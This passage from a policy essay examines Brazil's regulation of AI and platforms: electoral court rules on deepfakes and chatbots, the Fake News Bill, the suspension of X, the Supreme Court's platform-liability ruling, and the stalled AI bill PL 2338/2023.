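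Later events fit only part of his account of the lobbying. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, recall that in 2023 Sam Altman and other technology leaders asked the US Congress for "extensive and preventive" regulation, including an agency to license AI models. By mid-2025 the industry's message to Congress was very different, which they attribute partly to its realignment with the Trump government. The quick change supports Doria's suspicion that the companies were acting in their own interest. But if they had mainly wanted rules to keep out open rivals, they would still have had that reason in 2025. The large companies weren't united in 2024 either, since Meta was giving away its Llama models when Doria wrote.

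One way to reduce the conflict is to punish people for what they publish without restricting the model, as Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has mostly done.

### Deepfakes in Brazilian campaigns

Doria has made no known statement on AI in Brazilian campaigns, including the one for the October 2026 elections. In the *Ponto de Partida* episode of 27 April 2026, he predicted a hellish election, but apparently for reasons other than AI. The published description mentions a Workers' Party manifesto that blamed liberals, a right-wing promise to pardon people who attempted a coup, and the lack of a liberal candidate, but not AI.

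During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, before ChatGPT existed, people shared a well-known doctored video of *Jornal Nacional*, the country's main television news programme. In it, the presenter Renata Vasconcellos appeared to announce a poll with the candidates' positions reversed.

The TSE wrote its first detailed rules on AI for the municipal elections of 2024. Slides by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, set out the main ones:

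- Campaigns may not use deepfakes.
- They must tell voters when they have used AI to make campaign material.
- Chatbots may not pose as real people.
- Platforms are liable if they fail to follow the rules against disinformation.

The ban on deepfakes covers synthetic audio and video that a campaign uses to help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted has agreed to it. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if already elected, lose the office. The ban applies whether the campaign used an open or a closed model.

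A Digital Forensic Research Lab study, cited by the Canadian AI research consortium IVADO (2025), found at least 75 cases in the six months before the 2024 municipal elections in which local politicians or their supporters used AI to make images, audio or video to promote themselves or damage opponents. That is very few for elections held in more than 5,500 municipalities, but it is a minimum, because researchers can't see most of what people send one another on WhatsApp.

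Five women candidates were victims of pornographic deepfakes. IVADO notes that such attacks often discourage women from taking public office, which can happen even if no voter believes the images. Doria worries about disinformation, but the clearer harm here was to the women depicted. These cases also come closest to his point about filters, since closed image generators generally refuse to make pornography of real people. The count doesn't include which tools were used, so it doesn't show whether open models were responsible.

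For the 2026 elections, the TSE's Resolution 23.755/2026 added rules that forbid chatbots from recommending, ranking, favouring or giving opinions about candidates, according to *Boca de IA* (2026), ITS Rio's series of tests of how AI systems respond when someone asks whom to vote for. In August the court also announced an agreement with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The agreement provides for a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and election officials, according to the TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026).

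These measures work best on closed systems. ElevenLabs can refuse to clone a candidate's voice because customers must use its service, but nobody can block a campaign volunteer from cloning it with a model they have already downloaded. To that extent, the TSE's experience supports Doria's view that closed tools are easier to keep safe. The court still needs its ban on publication for content that these measures don't prevent.

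That ban proved difficult to apply. On 11 August 2026, five days before official campaigning began, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026) reported that the judges were due to meet in private to discuss criteria for cases involving synthetic content. A week later, Richter's *TSE debate combate à disseminação de deepfake nas eleições* (2026) reported that they were still debating how to curb deepfakes.

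The definition may be part of the trouble. Doria describes deepfakes as false images that seem entirely genuine. The TSE's ban applies whether or not anyone is fooled, so on a literal reading it could cover an obvious caricature that uses a candidate's synthetic voice. Parties have good reason to test the ban's limits. In 2025 the Workers' Party used openly artificial AI videos to campaign for higher taxes on billionaires, banks and betting companies.

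A month before the October elections, Peixoto (2026) wrote in *Eleições 2026* that generative AI was taking disinformation to a new level. That was a warning about what might happen, and no study of the role AI played in the elections has been found. The 2024 figures are still the better evidence, although the tools have improved a great deal since then.

### Three disputes over platforms

Most people who see deepfakes see them on platforms. Brazilians have fought in Congress and the Supreme Court over platforms' duties to the public. No dated statement by Doria has been found on the Fake News Bill, the 2024 suspension of X or the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling.

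The closest example is the *Ponto de Partida* React edition of 24 April 2026, in which Doria answered questions about freedom of expression. It dealt with a move by the Attorney General's Office, at the request of the deputy Erika Hilton, against people who had criticised a bill on misogyny in social media. According to Meio's description, the office "tried to silence" politicians, comedians and journalists. If that wording reflects his opinion, he distrusts government requests to remove political speech. This is not a reliable guide to his position on the other three disputes, because they involve different powers and kinds of content.

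The Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020) would have placed duties on platforms with more than 10 million users. Coutinho and Kira supported it in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (2023) and stressed that it went well beyond punishing people who spread or finance disinformation. The Chamber of Deputies was due to vote on the bill in May 2023, but its leaders postponed the vote and never held it. The liberal group Livres had argued in *PL da Censura ameaça a liberdade de expressão e amplia insegurança jurídica* (2023) that a committee with power to approve rules of conduct for social networks would let the state interfere too much, and that the text was too ambiguous for companies to follow.

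That fight is a useful test of Doria's wish for legislators and the public to decide. On 1 May 2023 Google publicly opposed the bill. *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, a study of the online debate by FGV, a Brazilian university, found that Google's intervention angered the bill's supporters and brought more of them into the discussion, though opponents remained the majority. Some opponents also spread lists of Bible verses that the bill would supposedly treat as hate speech. There was a public debate, but one of the companies under discussion had an enormous audience, and part of the argument was about provisions that didn't exist. In an opinion at the Câmara dos Deputados, a lawyers' institute blames the missed vote on an alliance between the big technology companies and the far right. That explanation leaves out critics like Livres, who objected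 to the bill's text.

In August 2024 Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X, Elon Musk's social network, across Brazil. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had refused to name a legal representative in the country, where X had about 20 million users. It also reported that a panel of five judges unanimously confirmed the order, along with fines for people who used a virtual private network to get round it. X returned in October after naming a representative and paying its fines.

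Critics accused Moraes of exceeding his powers and undermining free speech. The bar association and Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, also objected to the freezing of money belonging to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, according to Correio Braziliense's *Bloqueio do X acirra a disputa ideológica* (2024). Carreiro and Cruz treat the dispute as a matter of national sovereignty, because a foreign company controlled a central channel of public debate. The two concerns are compatible, since a country can be entitled to make X obey its courts and still go too far by fining ordinary users.

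Under the general rule in Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was usually liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional. According to ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a notice about content involving a crime or other unlawful act, but offences against honour, such as defamation, still require a court order. According to a University of Sussex policy brief, the ruling also points to a duty of care where certain content circulates on a massive scale.

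The main objection is that companies will remove lawful posts to avoid being sued over what they leave up, since they are rarely held liable for removing a post. Justice André Mendonça, who dissented, defended citizens' right to distrust institutions.

The rule that applies to a deepfake depends on what it shows. A pornographic fake of a candidate probably falls under the notice rule. A fake recording of the candidate confessing to taking a bribe may count mainly as an offence against honour, so the victim would need a court order unless the TSE's stricter campaign rules applied. The fake confession is closer to the political disinformation that worries Doria.

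### How PL 2338/2023 works

PL 2338/2023 is much broader than any of these measures. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in May 2023, and the first article of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* lists protecting fundamental rights and the democratic system among the bill's aims. The relevant version is now the one the Senate passed in December 2024.

The bill classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when the authorities use it for mass surveillance. The Senate text goes further and bans live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions mainly for policing.

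| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Autonomous weapons; social scoring by public authorities | Forbidden |
| High risk | Hiring; student selection; medical diagnosis | Testing, records, measures against bias and an assessment of the effects on people's rights |
| Other systems | A spam filter | Lighter general duties |

People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest its decision and request human review. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants, for example, would have to check the system for discrimination and be able to explain a rejection to the applicant. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais per breach or 2% of turnover.

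The bill also requires systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier, so that others can check where it came from. This requirement has the same weakness as a filter, because someone with a private copy of an open model may be able to remove the identifier. Before passing the bill, senators took social networks' recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list, so the bill would do fairly little about a platform that shows a deepfake to millions of people.

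A new national system, known as SIA, would regulate AI, with the data protection authority as its coordinator. Existing regulators would keep their own fields, such as health or banking, and the data protection authority would cover the rest. It could also set general guidelines that the other regulators must follow. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asks how the authority's role of filling gaps fits with its power to guide everyone else. A bank, for example, would need to know whose interpretation counts when two authorities disagree about its AI system.

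Under the copyright rules, developers would have to disclose which protected works they used for training. Owners could refuse permission, and developers of commercial systems would have to pay for the works they use. Research bodies, libraries and schools would get exceptions for non-commercial work.

### From the Senate to an unfinished vote

The Senate spent about nineteen months on the bill. Its committee had planned to vote in July 2024, the month of Doria's essay, but its president, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a new version on 28 November, which he said balanced fundamental rights with technological development, according to Brasil de Fato. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December and sent it to the Chamber.

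Eighteen months later, the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out an immediate vote in June 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) adds that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. He had a practical reason, since any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back there. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. No report of a later vote has been found, so the bill was probably still in the Chamber in early December 2026.

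### The case for the bill, the case against and Doria's likely view

Supporters want companies to deal with discrimination before a system goes into use. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights groups, argues in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that AI will otherwise reproduce the discrimination already present in Brazilian society. This is a strong argument for the high-risk duties, because a rejected job applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. Artists and publishers have a separate interest. Egydio and Drummond warn that AI could have devastating effects on creators, since developers train their systems on large amounts of artistic and journalistic work.

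The main argument against the bill is cost. A large company can spread the expense of lawyers, assessments and copyright payments over millions of customers, while a Brazilian start-up can't. Some critics complain instead that the bill promises rights without strong enough means of enforcing them. Delay also causes problems. Startupi describes companies as stuck in a regulatory vacuum while they also have to meet the TSE's demands, and Ribeiro told PB Agora that Brazil cannot miss its opportunity in the digital economy (*Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

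We found no statement by Doria on PL 2338/2023, so what follows is inferred from the 2024 essay. He would probably welcome a law made in Congress, since he asked for legislators to be involved. He might also prefer rules on how AI is used over a licence for every model, because such rules leave more room for open developers.

The copyright rules would be harder for him to accept. OpenAI or Google can afford to pay for training material more easily than a group that gives its model away, so the payments could produce the concentration he fears. He also argues that Chinese developers lose time asking for permission to use information. A copyright owner's refusal would also leave a developer with less data, though it isn't censorship. But Doria founded a news outlet, and publishers are among those who could be paid.
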